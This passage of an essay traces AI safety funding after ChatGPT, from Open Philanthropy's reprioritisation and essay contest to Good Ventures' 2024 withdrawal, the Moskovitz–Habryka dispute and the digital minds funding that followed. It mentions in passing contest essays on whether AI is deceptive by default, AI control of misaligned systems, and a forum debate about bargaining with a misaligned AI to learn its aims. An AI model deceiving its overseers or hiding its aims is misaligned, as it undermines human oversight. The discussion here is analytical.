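Public concern grew quickly. In May 2023 many leading AI researchers signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October, and Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit in November. The United States, Britain and Japan set up government institutes to test AI systems. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety and many of the experts in these debates, so it was well placed to benefit from the attention.

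However, ChatGPT does not seem to have prompted Open Philanthropy's decision to reconsider how it divided its money. In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Berger dated the decision to autumn 2022. He explained that the longtermist areas could now absorb more money, and that Open Philanthropy's assets had lost almost half their value that year, which made trade-offs between causes sharper. He did not mention ChatGPT as a reason.

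A year later, Berger (2024) reported in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that the review favoured putting additional money into catastrophic risks if staff could find good enough projects. One reason was that assets had fallen to about 25% below their level at the end of 2021. A donor with less money must set a higher standard for grants, and even a slightly higher standard excludes many global health projects, because most of them offer similar value for money. Projects on catastrophic risk vary much more, and the best exceed the standard by so much that a small change in it doesn't affect them.

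The loss of FTX was the next reason, and Berger's reasoning here concerned money that FTX had not yet given. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund eventually to grant tens of billions of dollars. It assumed that the benefit of spending grows with the logarithm of the total:

benefit = k × ln(F)

extra benefit per additional dollar = k / F

Here F is the total that donors are expected to spend on a problem and k is a constant. When F halves, the next dollar does twice as much good. Berger estimated that FTX's collapse had cut expected funding by more than half, so the value of an extra dollar had more than doubled. The argument depends heavily on a forecast that he called very wrong in hindsight. If Open Philanthropy had predicted from the start that FTX would give only what it actually gave, the same formula would have implied a much smaller change.

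Only Berger's remaining reason was about AI. ChatGPT had brought the subject more news coverage, but he still saw little philanthropic money for it from other donors. New laws, summits and institutes suggested that policy work could now achieve more. He had also come to expect larger effects from AI, although some colleagues had already thought breakthroughs like ChatGPT were likely. For those colleagues, ChatGPT was stronger evidence that governments had become willing to act than that AI was dangerous.

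All three reasons favour spending more on catastrophic risks, so the outcome cannot show how much each contributed. The first two apply as much to pandemics as to AI, and none favours misalignment over misuse, or the reverse. Berger's argument about governments is the most likely of his arguments to change the kind of work that gets funded, since it favours policy over laboratory research.

### What changed in 2023

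Spending on AI by Open Philanthropy, the largest grantmaker, did not rise sharply after ChatGPT. Berger wrote that grants for catastrophic risks as a whole had not "increased much yet" in 2023, and that the expansion was "more about staffing than funding". The organisation more than doubled its staff over two years, to about 110, and started a large hiring round for its catastrophic-risk teams. Karnofsky, its co-founder, took leave in March 2023 to work on AI safety standards, and later left the chief executive's job to work on AI risk full time.

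Some of the new work responded directly to language models. Open Philanthropy asked for proposals for tests of how well AI agents carry out tasks and for research on how language models will affect the world. In the spring Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its AI policy grants, published twelve ideas for US AI policy, and Open Philanthropy sent them to its newsletter readers in May.

Misuse also became more prominent in the work of Open Philanthropy's grantees. Berger mentioned one group of researchers who found that language models could help people with little training to develop new pathogens. RAND, another grantee, reported that current models did not increase the risk. He cited this disagreement to answer critics who thought that Open Philanthropy had too much influence over the policy debate. The two papers show that by 2023 its grantees were studying a danger that the Future Fund had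 addressed largely through its biosecurity grants. They also show why critics were suspicious, since a single organisation had funded people on both sides of the question.

### The AI Worldviews Contest

Ten days after the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy said it would replace the Future Fund's abandoned essay prize. Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, promised a new panel of judges and later confirmed that essays posted since 23 September 2022, the day of the original announcement, could compete. The contest opened on 10 March 2023 with two questions from Open Philanthropy:

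1. How likely is it that someone develops AGI by 1 January 2043?
2. If someone develops AGI by 2070, how likely is it that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe because it loses control of an AGI system?

Open Philanthropy defined AGI much as Beckstead had, as AI able to do nearly all valuable tasks at about human cost or less.

Like the earlier contest, this one left out misuse, although a reader of the first announcement had objected that people might use AI to cause a catastrophe well before AGI exists. Another reader, who thought effective altruists held unusual opinions about AI, wanted judges with a wider range of views. Jason Schukraft, who ran the contest, replied that he shared the worry and hoped the contest would help a little to counter groupthink.

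Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries. Six won prizes, two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won a first prize. They argued that if investors expected AI to make everyone much richer or to kill them within decades, people would save less and interest rates would be high. Rates were not high, so either investors were wrong or such AI was not close. Critics replied that most investors had never thought about AGI, in which case interest rates are weak evidence of when it will arrive. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for disputing the claim that human evolution shows how an AI system's abilities could suddenly outgrow its training in good behaviour.

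The other winners argued that deceptive AI was unlikely by default, that systems trained to imitate people were probably safe, and that historical comparisons or a different treatment of uncertainty could inform estimates of the risk. Alex Bates's entry, on the treatment of uncertainty, shows how much an estimate can depend on method. He combined experts' estimates using the geometric mean of odds, which gives the most alarming answers less weight than an ordinary average does. If one expert says 1% and another says 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, while the geometric mean of odds is about 9%. One commenter argued that Bates's headline figure should have been the ordinary average, which was 9.7% on his data. Others thought it was a more serious fault that he assumed the steps towards catastrophe were independent.

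A separate $75,000 went to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of human extinction. Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI.

No published evidence links the contest to a changed grant. When a reader asked what Open Philanthropy had learned, Schukraft answered that the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He added that the winners were naturally more sceptical of the danger than the judges, because the contest had sought challenges to the judges' views. Nobody from Open Philanthropy replied in that discussion to a follow-up question about which judges had changed an estimate. Berger's review recommended more money for catastrophic risks, whereas judges persuaded by the essays would be expected to worry less about misalignment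 and perhaps give it less money. The reasons he listed did not include the contest.

### Foundations concerned with societal harms

ChatGPT also prompted donors outside effective altruism to act. On 1 November 2023, the first day of the British summit, the White House announced that ten American foundations had committed more than $200 million to AI projects in the public interest. They included the Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Mozilla and Open Society foundations and the Omidyar Network. The foundations aimed to protect democracy and rights, develop AI that benefits the public, help workers adapt, make AI more transparent and accountable, and support international rules.

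These aims mostly concern societal harms. Vice President Kamala Harris, whose priorities the foundations pledged to advance, explained the reasoning in a speech in London that day. She argued that the world should address dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons, but that people were already suffering from AI. If a faulty algorithm costs an old man his health insurance, she said in effect, the threat is existential for him. A person can accept this and still think that loss of control is the larger danger. The disagreement is partly about how likely a future catastrophe is and partly about how to weigh it against present harm.

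In October 2025 ten foundations formed Humanity AI, a coalition that pledged $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, humanities and culture, work and the economy, and security. Its members argued that a handful of companies should not decide alone how AI changes people's lives. Six of the ten had joined the 2023 pledge, so adding the two sums could count some money twice. The new members included the Mellon Foundation, which supports the arts and humanities, and the Lumina Foundation, which works on education after high school. Their interests help explain why the coalition chose culture and education, which had not been separate aims in 2023.

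ChatGPT is a better explanation for when donors gave more than for which risks they chose, as the contrast between Ford and Open Philanthropy shows. Ford had funded civil rights and workers' organisations for decades and saw AI as a new threat to both. Open Philanthropy had worried about loss of control since 2015 and saw the same events as a chance to act on that worry.

The *Overview*'s totals exclude these foundations. If the foundations spread the $200 million evenly over four years, they would add $50 million a year to the $80 million from the three AI safety funds. That would reduce the three funds' share of the combined total to about 62%, even if their own grants stayed the same. Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, more than the three funds spent on AI safety in 2023.

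## 2024: Good Ventures withdraws from some areas

In June 2024 Good Ventures, whose money still paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, announced that it would stop funding some of the work Open Philanthropy recommended. Good Ventures wrote that the areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grants and less than 10% of its grants in any one field. It would not close any programme entirely, and it expected to keep increasing its giving in the fields it already supported. By default, it would stop entering new causes in the near term. It had already told the grantees who would be the first to lose funding, and it apologised to them.

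Good Ventures attributed the withdrawal to its own growth. It had added many fields and strategies over the previous couple of years because Tuna and Moskovitz intend to spend down their fortune, which requires giving quickly. The additions took more of its leaders' time and energy than it had planned for, and with no staff of its own, it had few people to share the work. It now wanted a shorter list of strategies that its leaders had time for and on which they "feel more bought in".

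Good Ventures added that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It said that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities and that it hoped other donors would take some of them.

Open Philanthropy's chief executive passed on the news the same month, apologised to grantees for the surprise and called the field's dependence on one donor a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophes (Berger (2024), in *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*). He also warned that, even outside the areas Good Ventures was leaving, Open Philanthropy would now hold any grant to a higher standard if it might take up much of Good Ventures' limited time.

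For most of its first decade, Open Philanthropy's problem was finding enough good grants to meet Good Ventures' spending targets. By 2024 it was close to those targets. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) described this as the start of a major change of direction, in which Open Philanthropy would do more for other donors.

### Which areas it left

Later in 2024, the forum post *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* asked grantees what they had lost, because neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy had published a list. Moskovitz had explained in June that he was choosing to be less transparent because, in his experience, any further detail gave critics more to attack. He later added that the critics he meant were effective altruists, who wanted to argue about where each funding boundary lay.

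This made it harder for other donors to fill the gaps, as Good Ventures hoped they would, because they had to work out from comments and rumours where the gaps were. One reader wished Good Ventures had published both the areas it was leaving and the hazards it saw in them, so that others could decide whether those hazards bothered them.

The evidence for each area varies in strength.

| Area | Evidence | How firm |
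|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Berger named it as an area that staff had wanted to explore and Good Ventures did not plan to fund | Firm |
| Building the rationalist community | A grantee reported the exclusion, and Moskovitz defended it | Firm, but with unclear boundaries |
| Some right-of-centre AI policy | In October 2025 Open Philanthropy said that Good Ventures would now consider a wider range of it | Fairly firm, but known mainly in hindsight |
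| Some research on humanity's long-term future | The same statement in October 2025 | Extent unknown |
| Farmed invertebrates and wild animals | A grantee reported it, and Moskovitz gave insect welfare as an example | Firm |
| Gene editing | One commenter's list | Weak |

The last two rows are unrelated to AI. Of the other rows, only digital minds is itself a kind of AI risk. Right-of-centre policy groups can work on any of the risks, and community building trains and connects people who then choose what to work on.

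The grantee in the second row is Lightcone Infrastructure. Oliver Habryka, who runs it, became the most persistent critic of the decision. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising post from late 2024, he reported that Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone. The exclusion applied to any organisation that did almost any amount of "rationality community building", even if there was a strong case for funding its other work. The rationalists are the people around LessWrong who try to reason more accurately, and many of them worried about AI long before it was a common concern.

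Open Philanthropy had started to leave some of this work earlier. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) records two grants totalling $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did. Habryka had also asked for money to develop Lightspeed Grants, a programme he hoped would bring new donors into the field. He recalled that, after six months of delay, staff told him they were interested only in LessWrong. He had the impression that they thought his work on grantmaking was a waste of time. If he was right, Lightcone lost some of its funding because of Open Philanthropy's own judgement.

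Digital minds work is hard to place within the 5%. Berger called it a potential new area, so most of the funding it lost was money that Open Philanthropy had never granted. But in a reply to the same forum post, someone at the research group Rethink Priorities gave what they called a speculative estimate that the change had cost the group significant funding for research on digital sentience. The group may have been counting grants that it had reason to expect.

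### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz answered questions at length beneath Berger's post. He later deleted his forum account, so the stored discussion shows his comments without a name, alongside anonymous comments from other people. Two of his comments, including one about digital minds, also appear under his name on a copy of his profile page. In the rest, the writer writes as the owner of the money and offers to leave Open Philanthropy's board, and people call him Dustin in their replies.

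He mainly argued that money was no longer the scarce resource. He wrote that capital had come to feel almost infinite, and that he and his colleagues had assumed everything else was too, but energy, attention, political influence and tolerance for stress were all more limited. He spent some energy on nearly every cause, and found this harder for causes he was not convinced by.

He gave an example of each kind. He believed in Good Ventures' national political work, so he accepted the anxiety that someone might retaliate for it. He was less sure that money should go to insects instead of chickens, cows or pigs. After long thought he could still imagine being convinced, but he preferred that someone who felt strongly about insects take over. The sums were small, but such areas kept multiplying, so Good Ventures cut those where conviction was low and the potential for pain was highest.

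Moskovitz thought that delegating more of the decisions would not have solved this, because people held him responsible anyway. In 2019 Good Ventures funded unrelated work by a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city blamed him for Boudin's rise, and a public clarification helped only a little. When a reader suggested that Good Ventures endow an independent grantmaker, Moskovitz replied that he had once proposed this himself, but his team had told him it was naive to expect critics to accept the separation.

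He also felt some of the responsibility privately, and did not want to find that he had paid for a platform for "somebody I personally loathe".

He had also stopped trusting some of the results. Good Ventures first tried to remove only the grants that caused trouble, but he could not predict from his impressions at the time of a grant how it would turn out. He could not know everyone in the community, and had disagreed with the outcomes too often to trust the community by default. He wrote that he did not sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement either. After much thought he preferred to lose some potential value, and said of the rationalists, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore".

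He disagreed with the rationalists about decoupling, the habit of judging an idea separately from the other opinions of the person who holds it. He thought they had turned it into a test of purity, and that it drew in people with fringe opinions as long as one of their unpopular views was correct.

His worry about digital minds research was tactical. He thought it encouraged people to believe that AI safety is about "Terminator scenarios", in which machines become conscious and turn on us. AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways, and a system doesn't need feelings to pursue a harmful goal. If politicians dismissed safety work as science fiction, everyone in the field would suffer. He said he was not arguing against the research itself, and he included digital minds among the beings that deserve moral concern. He hoped another donor would fund the research and explain it to the public.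 He wrote that Good Ventures already had more than enough to do on AI safety.

FTX's collapse also contributed to the withdrawal. While the Future Fund existed, Moskovitz expected more donors to follow. After the collapse he no longer did, and he became preoccupied with how few donors there were. He had also seen the movement become less attractive to other funders, and suspected that the causes he was now leaving were partly responsible.

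### The argument over "PR risk"

Many readers concluded that Moskovitz was protecting his reputation, partly because of his reply to Habryka. Habryka had guessed that Tuna and Moskovitz disliked work that damaged their public reputation or was "weird" in ways that might cost them more. Moskovitz called this basically right and added that the costs fell on the wider movement as well. He later withdrew his agreement, explaining that he had read the second half of Habryka's sentence as covering costs other than reputation, while readers had taken the whole sentence to be about publicity.

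He kept objecting to "PR risk" as a summary. He wrote that it was too narrow because engaging with a field, persuading people and defending decisions all take energy, with or without press coverage. Eventually he asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing him.

The argument continued after Moskovitz left the forum. In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a later podcast episode, Habryka told Timothy Telleen-Lawton and a co-host that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own and sent a written response. A commenter on the episode quoted Moskovitz to argue that Habryka's account left out Moskovitz's other reasons and so made him look worse. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had objected to particular misreadings but confirmed the broad outline. Someone else suggested that Moskovitz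 valued reputation for its benefits, such as political influence and less time spent on disputes.

That last suggestion nearly reconciles the two, but it doesn't explain everything Moskovitz wrote. His doubts about insect welfare and his discomfort at paying for people he disliked had little to do with publicity. Reputation seems to better explain the withdrawal from research on digital minds, which he did not oppose but expected the public to misunderstand.

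It is also uncertain whether a change of donor would reduce the kind of harm Moskovitz feared. One commenter pointed out that other donors might be less careful about the movement's image, so the same work could attract more ridicule. An unfriendly journalist could mock digital minds research whoever paid for it. Moskovitz replied that spreading the work across donors reduces some of the risks some of the time. It would clearly reduce the demands on him, but whether it would protect AI safety's standing with politicians depends on how the new donor behaves.

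Another reader observed that most of the previous year's hostile coverage was about work that Good Ventures was keeping, especially on catastrophic risk from AI. Moskovitz expected plenty more such coverage, but said he belonged to the "less is less" school, meaning that fewer controversial projects would still bring fewer attacks.

### Habryka's case against the decision

Habryka had an interest in the outcome because his organisation, Lightcone, had lost funding, though much of his argument concerned other people's work. He objected mainly to how Good Ventures had described the change. From the email he received and what he heard privately, he concluded that it had not simply cut its number of priorities. Lightcone was ineligible even though it worked on AI safety, which was still a priority. He called the policy a blacklist of particular methods, associations and conclusions, and thought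 it dangerous in a subject as uncertain as AI risk. He argued that grantmakers should judge researchers by their consistency, predictions and record, because nobody knows in advance which line of inquiry will matter.

Moskovitz replied that he had to draw the lines of the exclusion broadly because he could not assess every grantee and his attempt at finer distinctions had failed. Habryka accepted this as a fair account of the motive but thought Berger's post should have made the nature of the policy clearer.

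Habryka argued that a movement that tries to control AI systems without asking whether they have moral value has "pretty seriously lost its path". He doubted that research on digital minds would embarrass anyone, since intelligent people would see why someone might ask the question. He also thought the research was relevant to AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned.

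Another participant explained one way the two might connect. If a misaligned system has preferences, people might offer it something it wants in return for revealing its aims, and to do that they would need to understand its preferences. A sceptic replied that the system would have good reason to suspect a trick, because its developers could fake such a deal much more easily than they could convince it that an honest one was real. Someone else thought that most questions about digital minds could wait until more advanced AI could help answer them. The reply was that answers might not come until a couple of years after such AI arrived, when there might already be vast numbers of digital minds. These arguments matter for judging how much safety suffered when Good Ventures stayed out of the field, but Moskovitz's decision did not depend on them, since he already thought the work deserved funding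 from somebody.

Habryka also believed that the decision would cost the field money. He thought Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb had become donors largely because of unusual work on subjects such as decision theory, mind uploading and the far future, some of which Open Philanthropy had supported. If this work declined, he expected fewer such people to join. Moskovitz doubted that the three would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy's grants, and suspected that a less eccentric movement could have built a much larger coalition.

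The donors' behaviour gives each side some support. Buterin had already supported MIRI, and in a fundraising post Habryka thanks him and McCaleb for giving Lightcone $1 million each in 2023. They evidently like the kind of organisation that Good Ventures was leaving. But if they were willing to fund such organisations themselves, those organisations could attract them without help from Good Ventures. Moskovitz's idea of a larger coalition is harder to check, because nobody can observe the donors who were put off.

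Finally, Habryka disputed that donors must defend everything they fund. He wrote that the world tolerates billionaires who buy yachts, so it would probably tolerate one who funded unusual research without explaining himself. The comparison probably understates the difficulty, because people can blame a donor for the opinions that grantees publish, the events they hold and the lobbying they do.

Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy's staff had for years discouraged him from building ways to bring in other donors. A reader was puzzled, since Tallinn already funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy's money could hardly make that fund more independent. Habryka explained that he had wanted money to develop a system that other donors could use. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear of the discouragement and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time the field had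 lost.

### What Open Philanthropy's staff could still recommend

When a reader asked whether Open Philanthropy could still do what it thought most effective, Habryka was confident that it could not. He predicted that its staff, if surveyed, would say they expected to lose a meaningful part of their most valuable grants, and he offered to bet on the result.

Berger called the question complicated. He said that staff had never decided alone, since every grant went through an overall review, and that they would now be somewhat more constrained. He expected them to disagree about how harmful this would be. But he confirmed that this time Good Ventures had not deferred to Open Philanthropy's view of the costs and benefits. When Habryka pressed the point, someone who appears to be Berger agreed that the lost grants were a "non-trivial" share and said that whether they were a "huge" one was a matter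 of judgement.

Habryka later wrote in his fundraising post that, as far as he knew, most of the Open Philanthropy staff who worked on AI safety and existential risk thought LessWrong well worth funding. He also reproduced results from a 2020 survey in which Open Philanthropy asked people it thought were doing good work in its priority areas which organisations had helped them. Open Philanthropy weighted the answers by how much impact it expected each person to have, then divided each organisation's costs by its resulting score.

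| Organisation | Cost per weighted point of impact |
|---|---|
| SPARC, a mostly volunteer-run programme | $9 |
| LessWrong | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours | $88 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism, with its forum | $223 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | $273 |

By this measure, LessWrong cost about half as much as 80,000 Hours for the same benefit. Habryka acknowledged that the survey was only one of many things Open Philanthropy considered. It counted only people whom an organisation had helped, so it missed the harms that troubled Moskovitz, such as a potential supporter leaving after reading something offensive. Still, the survey suggests that Good Ventures overrode a favourable estimate from its own adviser.

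The constraint may have reached beyond the explicit exclusions. In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Habryka suggested that staff who seldom speak to the donor cannot easily argue for an exception, so they might support a project only if it obviously carries little risk to the donor's reputation. If that is right, staff would drop some projects that Moskovitz would have approved, and outsiders would not see the effect because nobody would have rejected anything. This fits the higher standard that Berger announced, although Habryka was outside the organisation and could only infer how its staff behaved.

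Still, Habryka thought Open Philanthropy's overall effect was harmful even after allowing for Good Ventures' limits, though he was much less confident of this, and he cited other serious mistakes. In the comments on the episode, he corrected someone who had taken him to mean that Open Philanthropy would be doing well if Good Ventures had left it alone.

Moskovitz replied that the question could not be separated from the lack of other donors. Staff lost their best options, he argued, only because they had no other donor to refer them to. He added that he had never obstructed Open Philanthropy's work with other donors, and hoped that more donors would reduce a power he said he had never wanted.

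Berger had invited such donors to get in touch, and said that Open Philanthropy was open to supporting the excluded areas with their money. But an anonymous commenter wrote that, according to their sources, Open Philanthropy had told its staff that it no longer did this work, and had not suggested that they look for another donor. The commenter also suspected that some of its leaders disliked the areas too. Habryka advised any new donor with more than about $200 million to set up a separate organisation, because staff at Open Philanthropy would still have Moskovitz's preferences in mind. Moskovitz had some reason to agree that the association would be hard to break, since outsiders had linked him to Bankman-Fried even though the two ran separate foundations.

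### A donor who stayed

Good Ventures still had money and stayed in the field, and Moskovitz wrote that he believed the areas it left were all valuable, at least in expectation. The withdrawal counts as a within-donor change under the accounting introduced earlier, but arguments about the size of the risks seem to have played little part in it.

A donor with limited time can drop work that it rates highly. In an invented example, $1 million for digital minds research would do 10 units of good, $10 million for established technical safety research would do 80, and each would take 20 hours of the donor's attention. The digital minds research would do more good per dollar but less per hour.

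| | Good per $1 million | Good per hour of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | 10 | 0.5 |
| Technical safety | 8 | 4 |

Moskovitz noted that digital minds work needed little money at that stage, which makes it a good opportunity for a smaller donor. A donor short of money would fund it first, but a donor short of time would drop it, even if its estimate of the good the work would do had not changed. A shortage of time hurts small and unfamiliar areas most, because a small grant needs as much attention as a large one.

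A donor's conviction also affects this calculation. If a donor found digital minds so absorbing that the 20 hours felt like two, the research would do 5 units of good per hour and beat technical safety. The same grant can therefore be worth making for one donor but not for another who finds the work draining. This means Moskovitz's two reasons, limited energy and weak conviction, can be consistent, although some readers suspected he was changing his story.

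Moskovitz wrote that he had deferred to Open Philanthropy for a long time, until it became too much. In 2024 he and Tuna took back some funding decisions. For a grantee such as Lightcone, this was much like having the money pass to a new donor with different preferences.

The withdrawal probably had little effect on the overall mix of AI risks that got funded. Even if Good Ventures had dropped 10% of the AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2023, the maximum it allowed for any field, the cut would have been $4.6 million, less than 6% of what the three main funds spent that year. Some of the work it dropped, including Lightcone's, was in a separate programme for building the community around catastrophic risks, which had its own 10% limit. The effect on the field's smaller grantees was proportionally much larger. Lightcone had relied on three main funders and, with FTX gone and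 Good Ventures unwilling to fund it, had one left.

The percentages also leave out any programmes Good Ventures would have started. Staff had wanted to explore digital minds and might have built a programme there, as they had in other new areas. In October 2025 Good Ventures agreed to consider such grants again, but comparing yearly spending can't show how much it would have given in the meantime.

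## 2024 to 2025: who replaced Good Ventures, and its partial return

When Good Ventures narrowed its giving in June 2024, it hoped other donors would take over the work it dropped. Some did so in digital minds about a year later. It is harder to measure how much they took over in the other AI-related areas, partly because people who give through advisers seldom publish their grants. In October 2025 Good Ventures agreed to consider several of the dropped areas again.

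### Digital minds

Rethink Priorities gave no figure for its estimated loss of funding for research on digital sentience, the possibility that AI systems can feel. It had raised some replacement money, but no donor had made a long-term commitment. It still planned work on AI cognition and digital minds for 2026, and this was one of the areas it wanted to expand if it could raise $9.3 million for the year. It needed $7.5 million to stay the same size.

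In May 2025, Longview Philanthropy formed a Digital Sentience Consortium with two new donors, the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. The Navigation Fund gives away money from Jed McCaleb, one of the three donors who, in Habryka's view, had come to the field because of its unusual ideas. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, its interests within AI safety are misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AI systems.

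The consortium offered research fellowships, career-change fellowships and grants for applied projects. In *Digital Sentience Funding Opportunities* (2025), Longview's grantmaker for the field explained the decision by saying that only a few dozen people worked full time on these questions, and that society might soon create many systems whose nature nobody understood. Interest was also growing. Anthropic had devoted 22 of the 123 pages of its Claude 4 model card, the document that describes a new model and its risks, to whether the model might matter morally. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who doubts that AI will become conscious soon, had called it unwise to dismiss the possibility.

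Longview Philanthropy's *Digital Sentience Fund* describes the kind of work that followed. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers study whether AI systems meet proposed indicators of consciousness, legal scholars study how the law might represent digital minds, and a centre at New York University develops assessments and guidance that AI companies could use.

The sums were small by the standards of AI safety. If three dozen people each cost $150,000 a year, the whole field would cost about $5.4 million. That is a little over 1% of the $400 million in AI safety grants that the *Bulletin* attributes to Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor, in 2025. Good Ventures could have doubled the field without noticeably changing the overall mix of risks funded.

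Longview ran a second public call in 2026, with typical grants of $50,000 to $2 million. The top salary for fellows paid through a university was $120,000, up from $100,000 in Longview's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* the year before. Longview's *Request for Proposals* (2026) identified the small number of people working on the topic as the main bottleneck to progress, which suggests the field had largely replaced the money it might have had from Good Ventures. But more people might have been working on the topic in 2026 if a large donor had paid to train them in 2024.

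In 2024 Moskovitz had hoped for a donor who would also explain the research to the public, and Longview took on that job. Its call for applications invited people to track public opinion, develop messages and build a list of trusted experts. Longview worried that sympathy for AI models might block steps to reduce risk, and also that people might deny future evidence about what goes on inside the models. It preferred open-minded research to advocacy and wanted applicants to understand how digital minds bear on the risk of catastrophe.

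Longview's priorities for digital minds research changed as AI developed. In *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026), it wanted more work on what it would mean for an AI system to experience something as good or bad, which had received far less attention than whether the system is conscious. Researchers had made progress on whether models can report accurately on their own internal states. Trade between AI agents seemed more important now that agents acted more independently, and Longview invited experiments on it. Forum users had argued in 2024 about a related question, whether people could strike deals with misaligned systems.

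The largest commitment near the digital minds field comes from McCaleb's Astera Institute, which plans to spend over $600 million in a decade on research into how the brain produces conscious experience, cognition and intelligent behaviour, according to *Digital Minds in 2025*, a review of the year. Counted as digital minds funding, this would be about $60 million a year, far more than everything else in the area. But an institute could fund the same research without any interest in AI welfare, so the smaller figure, which excludes Astera, is the better measure of what replaced Good Ventures.

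### Conservative groups and AI policy

Evidence that Good Ventures avoided conservative groups comes from a dispute in late 2024. Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund anyone even close to right of centre. Someone replied only that this was false, and Habryka complained that readers learned nothing from the denial.

Other people looked for counterexamples. Open Philanthropy had paid a Norwegian think tank to build conservative support for foreign aid. It had made three grants for immigration work to the Niskanen Center, an American think tank with libertarian origins. In 2021 it had supported a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union. None of these grants was for AI policy. One commenter gave Open Philanthropy's list of 2024 grants to a language model and concluded that it contained no public counterexample in American politics. This check was weak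 because the model classified some of the grants oddly. Even if there were no such grants, the reason might be that few conservative groups worked on AI safety at the time.

The amount of money lost here is unknown. Donors other than Good Ventures may have paid for some of this work, but Open Philanthropy explained in its review of 2024 that its public database generally leaves out grants it recommends to other donors, because it doesn't want to take credit for them. In *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, Longview listed American policy advocacy among the underfunded priorities that its AI team supported in 2025, but didn't divide it by political leaning.

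Policy groups have a reason to prefer donors other than Good Ventures that does not apply to laboratory research. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that the source of a policy group's money affects its influence. Conservative groups benefit from visibly conservative donors, and groups working on European policy benefit from European ones. Moskovitz has given heavily to Democratic campaigns, so a conservative group that accepts his money may lose some of its standing with the Republicans it wants to persuade. Even if Good Ventures changed its mind about such groups, it could still be the wrong donor for many of them.

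### Research on the long-run future

The third area is research on humanity's long-run future, called macrostrategy. Researchers in this field study which large developments, such as the order in which new technologies arrive, should shape what people do now. Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy named a grantee it had lost in this area or said how much money was involved.

Habryka had feared for work on subjects such as decision theory, uploading human minds and how far a civilisation could spread through space. Some researchers in these areas can now apply for funding under other headings. In its 2026 call, Longview invited proposals on how legal and political systems should treat AI that has preferences and makes choices, on the danger that humans gradually lose influence to AI, and on what different forecasts of AI's future imply for digital minds. Researchers studying the long-run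 future could apply, though probably not those studying space settlement.

### LessWrong and Lightcone

Lightcone's loss is the easiest to quantify. Open Philanthropy's last two grants to it averaged about $1.5 million a year. Tallinn was its only remaining large funder, and in late 2024 Lightcone asked the public for donations.

The October 2025 reopening did not mention rationalist community building, the reason Lightcone had been excluded. But by the summer of 2026 Moskovitz was preparing to give money through a system that Habryka runs. *Lightcone Commons* (2026) is a joint funding system that uses the evaluation method of Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its first round aimed to distribute $15 million to $25 million. On the tentative list of donors, Tallinn would give $10 million if others gave another $10 million, and Moskovitz would give about $5 million, about half of the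 required match. Lightcone promised recommendations by 23 October 2026, and donors could withdraw before then.

The design suits a donor with Moskovitz's complaints. According to *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), donors choose whose evaluations to follow, bring their own evaluators or fund applicants directly. Moskovitz can keep control of what he pays for while other people do most of the searching. Habryka now has the platform for other donors that he had wanted to build with Lightspeed Grants. He says Open Philanthropy declined to fund that project and discouraged him from working on it. The $5 million would go to the round's applicants, so it doesn't show that Good Ventures is again willing to pay for LessWrong.

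### October 2025

On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was open to funding work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. Staff had not yet decided which programme would handle this work or whether to invite applications. Good Ventures would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a couple of smaller areas, such as research on the long-run future, but would judge these grants individually.

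Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the change and did not consider it huge. It was working with more donors, so it expected to find money for the most promising projects whether or not they suited Good Ventures. The next day it published its appeal for more donors, in which it still gave some conservative groups as an example of work that might not fit Good Ventures. The two statements are compatible, because Good Ventures had agreed to consider a wider range of such groups but had not promised to fund them all.

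Two weeks later it renamed its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) explained that the vast majority of the programme's grants still aimed to prevent catastrophes, and the new name better covered the rest. Digital minds research fits the new name more easily than the old one, because it concerns the interests of AI systems, which are not obviously a risk from AI.

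Good Ventures' agreement to consider grants does not mean that it made any. At the end of 2025, *Digital Minds in 2025* still described it as a donor that "appears now open" to the field. Longview issued the public call of summer 2026.

### Why Good Ventures came back

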